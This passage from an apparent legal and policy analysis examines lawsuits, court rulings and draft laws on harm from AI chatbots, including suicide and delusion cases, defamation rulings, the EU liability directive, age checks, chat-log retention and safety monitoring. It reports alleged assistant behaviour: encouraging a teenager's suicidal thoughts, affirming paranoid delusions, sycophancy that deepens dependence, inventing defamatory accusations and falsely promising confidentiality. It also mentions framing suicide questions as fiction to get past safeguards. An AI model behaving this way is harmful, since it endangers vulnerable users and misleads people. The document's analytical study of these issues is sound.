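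Garcia never had to prove her case, because on January 7, 2026, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalize the settlement or show good cause to reopen it. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four other cases. Law360's case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, records that lawyers were still arguing over their share of the money in February. Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and other judges are free to reject it.

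Conway's line between an app and its ideas is hardest to draw in cases of gradual persuasion. A missing age check is plainly a feature of the app. But if a companion chatbot slowly convinces a boy that his family doesn't love him, the harm comes from its messages, which the provider will call expression. The plaintiff has to trace those messages to a design choice, such as training the model to be affectionate or giving it a memory.

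### Defect and negligence

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April. The Raines alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts, given him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents. They blamed features of GPT-4o, including its memory, human-like manner, sycophancy and tendency to prolong conversations. In October 2025 they added an allegation that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on suicide before Adam died. The case is ongoing.

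California law gives a plaintiff two ways to prove a design defect. The plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or that the design caused the injury, in which case the company must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The second way helps people who sue AI companies, because the companies know far more than plaintiffs do about the alternatives they tested and rejected.

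A defect is hard to identify even with months of conversation as evidence. Suppose an assistant praises a woman every evening for eating a little less. No single message looks dangerous, and the same words might encourage someone whose doctor has told them to lose weight. An expert would have to show that the pattern was harmful and that a better design would have detected it without making the assistant useless to everyone else.

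The product also changes during that time. A provider may replace the model or its instructions several times a year, so the version that started the trouble may not be the one that made it worse. Replies also depend on the user's history, so to reproduce them an expert would need the old model, its instructions and the memories stored at the time. Usually only the provider has all of these.

Tran argues that courts will find it harder to tell a foreseeable design failure from an unforeseen use as sustained interaction shapes a system's replies. For example, a teenager may tell ChatGPT that his questions about suicide are for a story. The provider will say he got around a safeguard, while the family will say that any designer should expect teenagers to try this.

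On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post about people in crisis that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could degrade as a conversation got longer. This helps the families' argument because it comes close to admitting that the danger of long conversations comes from the design, although OpenAI could still argue that no better method existed.

### Causation

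In November 2025, OpenAI responded to the Raines' lawsuit by denying that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It argued that he had had suicidal thoughts for years, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use. American courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the chain of causation, with exceptions such as when the defendant had caused the mental illness that led to it or had a special duty to prevent it, as a hospital does. The Raines therefore have to show that ChatGPT contributed substantially to Adam's death and that his own decision doesn't relieve OpenAI of responsibility.

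In cases about drugs and chemicals, courts often ask whether the product can cause the kind of injury claimed, and then whether it caused the plaintiff's injury. Research on assistants provides little evidence about whether they can cause delusions or suicide. Kirk and colleagues, for example, measured attachment and engagement, not psychosis. A few users could be severely harmed even if the average effect is small, but each plaintiff has to prove that the assistant harmed them.

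Illness can also lead people to use an assistant more. Someone who is becoming paranoid may talk to ChatGPT all night because nobody else will listen, so heavy use before a breakdown doesn't prove that the use caused it.

Chat logs can help here by showing day by day whether the assistant introduced an idea or merely repeated it. Most families have weaker evidence of a friend's or a cult's influence. But counts drawn from the logs can mislead. According to the Raines' complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. An assistant also mentions suicide each time it recommends a suicide hotline, so a jury would have to read the messages.

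Later cases vary a lot in how difficult causation is:

- Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit by the parents of a woman who died in 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. If she followed the schedule, doctors can explain how it could have killed her.
- Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a plaintiff who already had bipolar disorder and intense delusions when he confided in ChatGPT. He has to separate the harm it did from the course his illness would have taken anyway.
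- In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. ChatGPT had apparently agreed with his suspicions that she was spying on him and poisoning him. Her estate sued OpenAI that December, although she was not the one using ChatGPT. The estate has to connect the replies to the delusion and the delusion to the killing, and show that OpenAI owed a duty to someone outside the conversation.

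### Damage

Death and physical injury clearly qualify as damage. Gradual persuasion usually does less visible harm. A user may lose friends, sleep badly, or spend a year in a relationship with a companion app that leaves them lonelier. Most American states restrict negligence claims for purely emotional harm, for example by requiring a physical injury or unusually severe distress. Product liability generally doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a user may need a different claim to recover the price of a subscription or money wasted on a delusional business plan.

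Such an injury is also hard to date. The time limit for suing typically runs from when the plaintiff discovered the harm or should have, but a deluded person may be the last to discover it. Meanwhile, a deletion policy may erase the chats.

Plaintiffs have concentrated on the gravest cases. In November 2025 lawyers filed seven suits against OpenAI in California, four over suicides and three by people who said ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a 2026 suit in which a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. In October the nonprofit Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

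Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 new complaints against OpenAI in two days. Tech Justice Law had already brought a dozen cases with other firms, and California has grouped many of them into a coordinated proceeding, No. 5431, so that one judge can manage them.

Eight of the 13 complaints came from state attorneys general, who can avoid much of the difficulty of proving causation and damage. They mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public about its products' safety. A state that sues over deception usually doesn't have to prove that a false assurance injured a particular person. The states also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. This lets them bring gradual persuasion before a court without having to trace how any one user declined.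 However, the money from a successful case would go mainly to the state rather than to users.

### False statements in Georgia and Germany

Defamation cases involve a specific false sentence, so they avoid the problem of gradual harm, but they can still fail, as in *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI in a Georgia state court, which ruled for the company on May 19, 2025, without a trial.

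Walters lost on several elements. The judge found that ChatGPT's disclaimers meant no reasonable person would have read the output as fact, and the journalist had quickly recognized the accusation as false. Quinn Emanuel adds that the judge took OpenAI's efforts to reduce false output as evidence that it had not been negligent. Walters also had no measurable damages, since the journalist was the only reader. Tran points out that OpenAI chose to win on these ordinary grounds instead of invoking Section 230 and risking a ruling that the statute doesn't protect the company.

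The judge's reliance on disclaimers might not apply to a companion app. A journalist checking a lawsuit has reason to heed a warning about mistakes, but someone who has confided in a character for six months may see the same warning every day and still trust the character.

A German appeals court was less sympathetic to the argument that everyone knows AI makes mistakes. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued a cosmetic clinic whose website chatbot had told a visitor in April 2025 that its two directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both were doctors, but neither had qualified as a specialist. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that its training material contained no such error, and that users would check the doctors' profiles.

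The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the clinic on May 12, 2026. It regarded the chatbot as a technical tool the clinic used to communicate with customers, and treated the false answers as the clinic's own commercial conduct. After the association's warning letter, the clinic had switched the chatbot off, then added an instruction and a keyword filter that stopped the false claims. The court took this as proof that the clinic had been able to control the output. It considered it irrelevant that nobody could explain how the model produced each answer.

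The clinic must stop making the claims or risk a fine of up to €250,000 per violation. It also had to pay the association €260 for the warning letter. The ruling was not final as of June, because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the ruling with a 2024 Canadian case, in which Air Canada had to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave wrong information about a bereavement discount.

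These two defendants used a chatbot to serve their customers. Two weeks after the Hamm ruling, a Munich court applied similar reasoning in its injunction against Google, which makes its own AI. Google argued that users could check its AI Overviews against the linked sources. According to the English translation that PPC Land (2026) published, the court answered that being able to disprove a statement through further research doesn't generally excuse the person who made it. It compared users to people who read only a newspaper's front page. Nothing in the overview indicated that it might be unreliable, so a provider that displays a prominent warning could argue that its case is different.

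In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) sees German courts converging on this result under different statutes. Besides the Hamm and Munich rulings, he cites a Frankfurt court that accepted such liability in principle and a Hamburg ruling on a chatbot's fabrication. *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (OECD, 2026) identifies that chatbot as Grok, which had falsely claimed that an association received government funding. Higher courts may disagree. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google is set to appeal the Munich ruling.

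The Hamm and Munich plaintiffs wanted the companies to stop repeating a false claim, so they didn't have to prove negligence or financial loss. That remedy suits statements that an assistant might make to anyone. It would do little for someone misled privately by an AI companion for months, because by the time of the lawsuit the harm has already happened and the companion may never repeat the exact words.

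### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised *Product Liability Directive* (2024) will give Europeans a stronger claim to compensation. It covers products, expressly including software, that are placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Claimants don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. They still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but several provisions make this easier.

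The directive defines damage to include death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Diagnosed depression or psychosis could qualify, but sadness after a companion app shuts down would not. The definition also covers the destruction or corruption of personal files. A breach of privacy doesn't count by itself, so a user whose only complaint is that an assistant stored their private information would have to rely on the GDPR.

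Claimants can also obtain evidence more easily. Those who present enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. This matters more in Europe than in the United States, where each side can usually demand the other's internal documents. For an assistant, the evidence might include old model instructions, safety tests and records of what the system stored about the claimant.

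The court presumes that a product is defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this type of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

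The last of them could help most in cases of gradual persuasion, since nobody can fully explain why a model wrote a particular reply. But causation would still be hard to prove if the user had already been through illness, divorce or isolation, because the company will blame those.

A larger uncertainty is whether the directive covers advice at all. Its recitals state that information is not a product, and exclude the content of digital files such as e-books. In *VI v KRONE* (2021), decided under the old directive, a newspaper's health column had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and was hurt, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. Providers will probably compare an assistant's reply to that column. Claimants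 can answer that the assistant is software, and that the defect lies in the software that generates the reply. This closely resembles the argument over Conway's distinction between an app and its ideas.

How the starting date applies is also open to dispute, because most of today's assistants were on the market before December 9. The directive treats a substantially modified product as new, even if the change comes from an update or the system's continued learning. A major new model would therefore probably bring an existing assistant under the new rules, but a small change to its personality might not.

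### What companies changed, and when

Companies have changed their assistants long before any verdict, often within days of a lawsuit. The table lists the main changes and the events that preceded them.

| Date | Change | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces model changes for minors and a notice after an hour of use | Garcia sues |
| December 2024 | Character.AI introduces a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls | Two Texas families sue, and the state opens an investigation |
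| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws an unusually sycophantic version of GPT-4o | Users complain publicly |
| August 4, 2025 | ChatGPT starts suggesting breaks during long sessions | Newspapers report on delusions |
| August 26, 2025 | OpenAI announces plans for parental controls and better crisis responses | The Raines sue |
| August 29, 2025 | Meta restricts its AI's conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romance | Reuters publishes Meta's internal rules, and a senator opens an inquiry |
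| September 29, 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls, including switches for memory and training, quiet hours and alerts about acute distress | The Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry, and parents testify to the Senate |
| October 27, 2025 | OpenAI reports changing its default model to respond better to delusions, suicidal thoughts and emotional reliance | The same pressures continue |
| November 25, 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for known minors | More suits follow, California passes a chatbot law and senators propose a ban |
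| January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages to protect minors | OpenAI had announced this in September, on the day of the Senate hearing |

No court ordered any of these changes. The evidence that litigation caused them is strongest for OpenAI's parental controls, which it announced on the day the Raines sued and released about a month later. But OpenAI must have been working on some of this already, because it could not have planned everything that day. Character.AI said in October 2024 that it had recently added a pop-up with a suicide hotline, so the feature came after Sewell Setzer's death but before his mother's suit.

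Other changes had little to do with lawsuits. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic model because users disliked and mocked it, and Meta acted after an embarrassing leak. When Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. It was also facing several lawsuits, which it had an obvious reason not to name as a motive.

The causes are hard to separate partly because lawsuits create publicity. Before the Raines filed their complaint, few people had read what ChatGPT wrote to a suicidal teenager. The complaint quoted it at length, newspapers repeated it, and Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia testified at a Senate hearing three weeks after the filing. A regulator could in principle have obtained similar chats, but it would probably not have published them.

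These changes affect the conversation itself much more than the changes European privacy regulators obtained, but most of them protect minors. A lonely adult on a companion app has gained some break reminders and perhaps a less flattering model, and the provider can reverse either without anyone's approval.

### Lawsuits that attack memory and data

A liability claim can also limit a company's data practices without relying on a privacy statute. If a jury decided that ChatGPT's memory feature was defective because it deepened a suicidal boy's dependence, OpenAI would have to restrict the feature or keep paying damages. Unlike a privacy regulator, the plaintiff would have to prove that the feature contributed to the harm.

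The Raines come closest to this. They allege that ChatGPT's persistent memory stockpiled intimate details about Adam and was one of the features that made him dependent. Among other remedies, they asked for the deletion of models and training data built from his conversations and from those of other minors whose chats OpenAI obtained without proper safeguards. That would be a model deletion order won through a wrongful death case. Garcia had asked for something similar in her unjust enrichment claim, which treated her son's data as a benefit the company should not keep. She settled, so the court never ruled on that remedy.

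Memory also matters in the Adams case. Soelberg had reportedly switched on ChatGPT's memory, so new conversations could continue the same delusional story. His case resembles the example of the man who suspects his neighbors, except that someone died. If OpenAI still has the old model and the stored memories, experts could test memory's role by giving the model his messages with and without those memories and comparing the replies.

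Several of the October 2026 suits challenge data practices, so the plaintiffs don't have to show that ChatGPT persuaded a child to do anything. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states accuse OpenAI of collecting and using children's data without proper consent or adequate age checks, and that Montana's suit includes claims under the state's privacy law. A separate class action, filed on behalf of a mother and her two children, concerns OpenAI's acquisition of children's data.

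Some of the same lawsuits also give providers a reason to analyze users' conversations more closely. The Raines allege that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm and that the company took no effective action. If they win on that point, a provider's safest response would be to monitor every user for signs of crisis and keep a record of what it finds.

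## When do privacy limits get in the way of safety?

A provider that watches for users in crisis has to examine conversations that a strict data rule might make it delete. Supporters of data rules argue that an assistant that knows less about its users can do less to manipulate them. But a provider that knows less may also fail to notice that someone is in danger, that a user is twelve, or that a user is planning an attack. If someone is hurt, the provider may have already deleted the conversations that could serve as evidence.

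### Noticing a crisis across conversations

Suppose a user tells an assistant on Monday that they feel like a burden to everyone. On Thursday, in a new chat, they ask how to find a good home for their dog. A friend who knew about both messages might worry, because people who plan suicide sometimes give away their pets. An assistant with no memory of earlier chats would probably just suggest a shelter. A delusion can be even harder to notice, because it may grow over months and a 30-day retention limit would delete the early messages.

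*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a system OpenAI has built for this problem. A model trained for safety reasoning writes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for "a limited time", which it doesn't specify, and distinguishes them from the memory it uses for personalization.

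OpenAI tested the system on difficult conversations that imitated emergencies. When the warning signs were spread over several chats, the rate of safe responses rose by 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52 percent in cases of harm to others. OpenAI didn't publish the before and after rates, so 39 percent could mean a rise from 30 to about 42 percent of cases or from 70 to about 97 percent.

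The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a note mistakenly recorded a novelist's questions about a character's suicide as the novelist's own plans, ChatGPT might give the novelist guarded answers, and the novelist wouldn't know why.

The system covers suicide, self-harm and violence, so it might miss the man who thinks his neighbors are spying on him unless he talks about hurting them. For delusions, OpenAI has relied more on training. It reports in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent. A model that has learned to recognize distress in the current conversation doesn't need a stored history to do it.

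Defenders of strict deletion can also point out that missing data was apparently not the problem in Adam Raine's case. If his parents are right that OpenAI failed to act on messages its own systems had flagged, longer retention wouldn't have fixed that. When a provider does need the history, it can keep a short note and delete the transcript, if the law allows the note. The People-First Chatbot Bill includes safety exceptions for such purposes.

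### Checking ages

A provider can't give children a safer version of its assistant without some idea of which users are children. Italy's regulator even treated Replika's lack of age checks as a breach of data minimization. But an age check collects data about adults too.

OpenAI uses the same age estimate to keep ads away from minors and to limit what ChatGPT produces for them. The signals include how long an account has existed and the age its owner gave, according to *Our approach to age prediction*. OpenAI automatically moves users it estimates to be under 18 to the version it announced in August 2026 in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, which limits romantic roleplay and content that promotes unhealthy dieting, among other things.

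OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that an adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can prove their age through Persona, an outside verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes them within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops predicting that person's age. Adults who don't want their habits analyzed therefore have to show another company their face or ID, or email OpenAI an objection, which it may reject.

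When Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors, it announced that it would similarly combine its own age model with Persona. Google estimates the ages of American account holders from signals such as their searches and the videos they watch. Providers also check identity for reasons unrelated to age. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* (2026) that OpenAI requires developers to verify a physical ID before using its advanced models, and that Anthropic has announced identity checks for Claude.

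The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, opposes mandatory age verification. It argues that adults lose their anonymity, that people without documents lose access, and that the collected documents attract thieves. The risk of theft is well established. In 2025 hackers attacked a customer service contractor for the chat platform Discord and may have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users, some of whom had sent them to dispute a decision about their age. Anonymity matters particularly to users of AI assistants, because they may tell an assistant things they wouldn't want linked to their identity.

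Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* raises a different objection, based on free expression. The group worries that broad age limits would keep both children and adults from using chatbots to learn and create. It would rather give minors a restricted version than ban them, but providers would still have to work out which users are minors.

The most practical answer is to reduce how many people must prove their age and how much the provider learns when they do. OpenAI's sequence reduces the number of people, since most adults never have to show a document. The European Commission has developed an app that limits what the provider learns by letting people prove they are over 18 without revealing their name or birth date. Someone still has to check a document before the app can confirm its user's age.

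A provider can also give some protections to every user. If its companion app never pleads with anyone to stay, the provider doesn't need to find out which users are 15 to protect them from that. This works less well for sexual fiction, which many adults want and children shouldn't get.

### Chat logs as evidence

Injured users may need chat logs to prove their claims, and auditors and researchers need them to check what an assistant does. The largest dispute over this evidence came from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build ChatGPT, and other news organizations later joined. The plaintiffs wanted chat logs to see how ChatGPT used their journalism in its answers.

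OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) explains that Wang wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement. For example, people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might have been more likely to delete those conversations.

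The order applied to users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It also covered businesses that connected their own software to OpenAI's models, unless OpenAI had agreed not to log their messages. OpenAI stored the deleted chats separately and gave access only to a small legal and security team. These users couldn't get their chats erased, though almost none of them had anything to do with the lawsuit.

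The newspapers and OpenAI agreed to end the preservation order as of September 26, 2025, and the court approved the agreement on October 9. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to dozens of listed websites, many of them apparently news sites. OpenAI may therefore still have a copy of a chat that someone in Ohio deleted in the summer of 2025, though probably not of one deleted by someone in Lyon.

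A separate dispute was about which logs the newspapers could read. OpenAI says the newspapers once demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The National Law Review reports that OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, which it called "surely more than enough", and that the newspapers accepted. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample and hand over only conversations that involved the newspapers' work. Wang rejected that proposal in November.

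In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), OpenAI objected that more than 99.99 percent of the conversations were unrelated to the claim that ChatGPT's answers copied articles. But Wang considered such conversations relevant to OpenAI's defense of fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. They could show, for instance, how often people use ChatGPT as a substitute for a newspaper.

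District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders in January 2026 and rejected the privacy objection, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. Stein reasoned that users had voluntarily submitted their chats to OpenAI. That is true, but it does little to reassure users who later deleted their chats.

In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The dispute then shifted from what OpenAI had to disclose to whether it had complied. In July, The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) accused the company of deleting or compressing billions of conversations so that nobody could search them, and of redacting the sample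 until it was "unusable".

OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the Times of invading the privacy of people unconnected to the case, according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). The Times' lead lawyer told Reuters (Brittain) that OpenAI had called searching its logs invasive while hiding that it had already done such searches. If so, OpenAI used its customers' privacy partly as an excuse. The judge doesn't appear to have ruled on the motion. The case was still awaiting summary judgment on November 2, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

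Most injured users would need far less data than the newspapers did. The Raines' case depends mainly on one boy's conversations, which his family can agree to disclose. A plaintiff trying to prove that a provider ignored a widespread problem might need other people's chats, but a court could have a neutral expert search them and report only the totals. The plaintiff would then have to trust the expert's search, and judges won't always accept this arrangement. Wang, for example, insisted on full conversations even when most were unrelated to the case.

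### Scanning for misuse

Providers also look for people who might use an assistant to hurt others. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that analyze users' messages and behavior. When these systems flag a conversation, trained reviewers can read it and examine surrounding conversations and patterns of behavior over time. OpenAI may ban the user, and it notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may tell the parent about signs of acute distress. OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not report self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

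The most serious known failure of OpenAI's monitoring came after its scanning had detected a user's violent content. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025, and employees discussed telling the Canadian police, but the company decided that the conversations didn't meet its threshold for doing so. In February 2026, the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's policy from April 2026 describes its criteria for contacting the police as flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention a target, a method and a time.

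A looser threshold will catch more people who are dangerous, but also more who are harmless. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. If a detector caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of everyone else, it would flag about 1.1 million people correctly and 8 million by mistake, so roughly seven out of eight alerts would be false. People planning a shooting are much rarer, so a detector with the same error rates would flag far more people by mistake for each one it caught.

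The harm from a false alert depends on what the provider does next. A gentler reply barely affects the user, but a stranger reading the chat invades their privacy, and a police visit can be dangerous for someone who is already distressed. In 2021, Google's scanning system flagged photos that a San Francisco father had taken of his son for a doctor. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account.

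People may also stop asking for help if they fear being reported. New mothers, for example, sometimes have unwanted thoughts about harming their baby, with no intention of acting on them. A mother who thinks an assistant might call the police has a good reason not to mention these thoughts.

Privacy advocates have a stronger case against what providers do after a scan than against all scanning. A provider could let software change the assistant's reply freely but set a higher threshold for letting a person read the chat, and a still higher one for calling the police. It could also publish how many reports it makes and how many turn out to be mistaken. These measures wouldn't satisfy people who object to any automated reading of private conversations, though an assistant has to process every message to answer it.

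### Designs that ease the conflicts

Processing on the user's own device avoids much of the conflict because the provider never receives the conversation. Apple's Communication Safety feature already works this way, checking images on a child's device for nudity without sending them to Apple. People can also run small language models on a laptop or a good phone, but the leading assistants run on their providers' servers because their models are too large for those devices.

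A smaller model would probably miss more warning signs. The provider couldn't investigate a threat or call for help, and the user could switch the detector off. The only record of a harmful conversation might be on a phone the user has wiped, or one that an abusive partner can open.

A provider can keep safety records apart from the data it uses for personalization and advertising. OpenAI's safety summaries are the clearest example in use. This lets ChatGPT remember that someone was suicidal without mentioning it when they ask for a recipe. But it also creates a list of people at their most vulnerable, and the list's protection depends on the provider's access rules. Character.AI linked risk scores to the chats of users it had flagged, and after it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, state attorneys general had to ask the court to keep sensitive data out of the sale. A law that permits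 safety records should therefore forbid their sale and set a date for deleting them.

A provider can combine short retention with a hold after an incident. It deletes ordinary chats after, say, 30 days, but freezes an account's records when the user complains, its systems detect a crisis, or someone threatens to sue. American companies already have to preserve relevant evidence once they can expect a lawsuit. The final agreement in the Times case took a similar approach going forward, covering only accounts linked to the listed websites.

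Deciding what counts as an incident is difficult. Gradual harm may never trigger a hold, and a family may not learn for months that a dead relative had been confiding in a chatbot. A hold triggered by a death or a long unexplained absence would help, but the provider would need a way to learn of the death. Letting users download their own chats would also help, but this would leave a copy on their computer.

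Researchers need access to more than one person's conversations. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks, but this requirement applies to an assistant only if the European Commission classes it as one of these services. Vetting takes time, and each additional reader increases the risk of a leak.

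Some researchers have worked with limited access to conversations. Dash and colleagues used records that ChatGPT users had donated, although people who volunteer their chats may not be typical users. Anthropic's Clio, a tool from 2024, has a model summarize and group conversations so that analysts see only topics that many users share. This protects individuals' privacy well, but it could hide the few users with severe delusions, whom a safety researcher would most want to find.

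## How do new chatbot laws combine data rules, design duties and liability?

Recent American chatbot bills usually combine several kinds of rule instead of regulating only an assistant's data or only its answers. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) presents one of the broadest combinations. It is a model bill, a draft that advocates offer for legislatures to introduce, written on behalf of the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. According to EPIC, more than 70 organizations have endorsed the bill and legislators have introduced it in several states. It covers any system that simulates conversation, and it protects adults as well as children.

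### The model bill's limits on data

Section 2 first limits the information that can shape a reply. A provider may use personal data "other than input data" only if the user has expressly requested something that requires it and has separately agreed to its use. For example, an assistant couldn't use someone's purchase history to suggest a dinner unless they had asked for something that depended on it and had consented.

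However, the exemption for input data is wide. It covers anything a user provides to a chatbot, including what they typed last year, so it leaves much of an assistant's memory unrestricted. An assistant could still bring up a user's old suspicion that his neighbors were spying on him. Notes that the system writes about a user are harder to classify, because the bill counts "derived data" and "inferences" as personal data. A provider would argue that a faithful summary is still the user's input. If courts agreed, the bill would allow the kind of short memory profile that made several models much more sycophantic in tests by Jain and colleagues.

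The advertising clause bars a provider from processing a chat log to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it, even if the user consents. ChatGPT's ads would break this rule even with personalization off, because OpenAI matches them to the current conversation. But a provider could still choose ads based on the user's location or on purchase records from advertisers, since the clause covers only chat logs.

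The bill's advertising clause covers processing a chat to decide whether to show an ad, even when the purpose is to protect the user. OpenAI, for example, reads conversations to keep ads away from people who are grieving or in serious financial trouble. The bill exempts safety work from its definition of emotional profiling, but not from the advertising clause.

The bill bans the sale of chat logs and, unlike many privacy statutes, makes no exception for the sale of a whole company. As worded, it would have barred Character.AI from auctioning its users' chats along with the platform. The company might still have been able to sell the risk scores it had attached to those users, because the ban covers logs but not the conclusions a company draws from them.

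Emotional profiling means inferring or classifying a user's "emotional characteristics or vulnerabilities". The bill's summary describes a limit on profiling without consent, but the legal text has no consent exception and allows profiling only as far as an express request requires. A model that detects grief and answers gently is inferring an emotion, so its provider would have to argue that a decent answer to the request required that inference.

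Providers would need adults' consent to train on their input and could not train on minors' input. The consent request would have to stand alone, and refusing would have to be as prominent as agreeing and take no more steps. Anthropic's 2025 pop-up would fail because its training switch was already on. Providers also couldn't give worse service to people who refuse training, which would be a problem for Google's practice of tying chat history and training to one setting. The definition of training leaves out changes that address "identified risks of harm", so a provider could still use a child's crisis conversation to make its model safer. This exception would also give providers a reason to label as much of their training as possible as addressing such risks.

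The weakest data rule is the five-year retention cap. It would not have removed any chats from the Character.AI sale, and it doesn't specify when the five years begin. The bill gives users a right to download their chat logs and personal data, but no right to delete them. In a state without a general privacy statute, users would still depend on the provider's deletion policy.

### The model bill's design duties and liability

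Section 3 requires a notice that the user is talking to a chatbot, before the first output and every hour thereafter. It also bars providers from implying that a chatbot is a licensed professional or that chats are confidential. The ban on implying confidentiality would have applied to the Character.AI "therapist" that promised secrecy. It might also prevent a provider whose system is private from telling users that it is.

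Section 4 covers design and requires providers to assess the risks of death, suicide attempts, psychiatric emergencies, emotional dependence and compulsive use, and to publish information about the assessment at least quarterly. If a provider knows or should know that a user is under 18, it must disable any feature that creates an unreasonable risk of these harms for that user. Memory or a romantic persona could qualify, depending on rules the state's attorney general would write.

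Adults get much less from this section, even though the drafters present the bill as protection for everyone. The version that Winters and colleagues published in January 2026 included a general duty to reduce risks to all users, as far as the attorney general's rules required it, but the June version drops that duty.

| Subject | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest retention of chat logs | 10 years | 5 years |
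| What the profiling limit covers | Personality and behavior | Emotional characteristics and vulnerabilities |
| What users can download | Chat logs | Chat logs and personal data |
| Risk assessment | Monthly, with a duty to reduce risks to any user | No fixed interval, but quarterly publication |
| Risky features for minors | No specific duty | Provider must disable them |

The June text also partly weakens the rule on profiling. A label such as "buys on impulse after midnight" describes behavior, so the January text clearly covered it. Under the June text, someone would have to persuade a court that the label describes a vulnerability.

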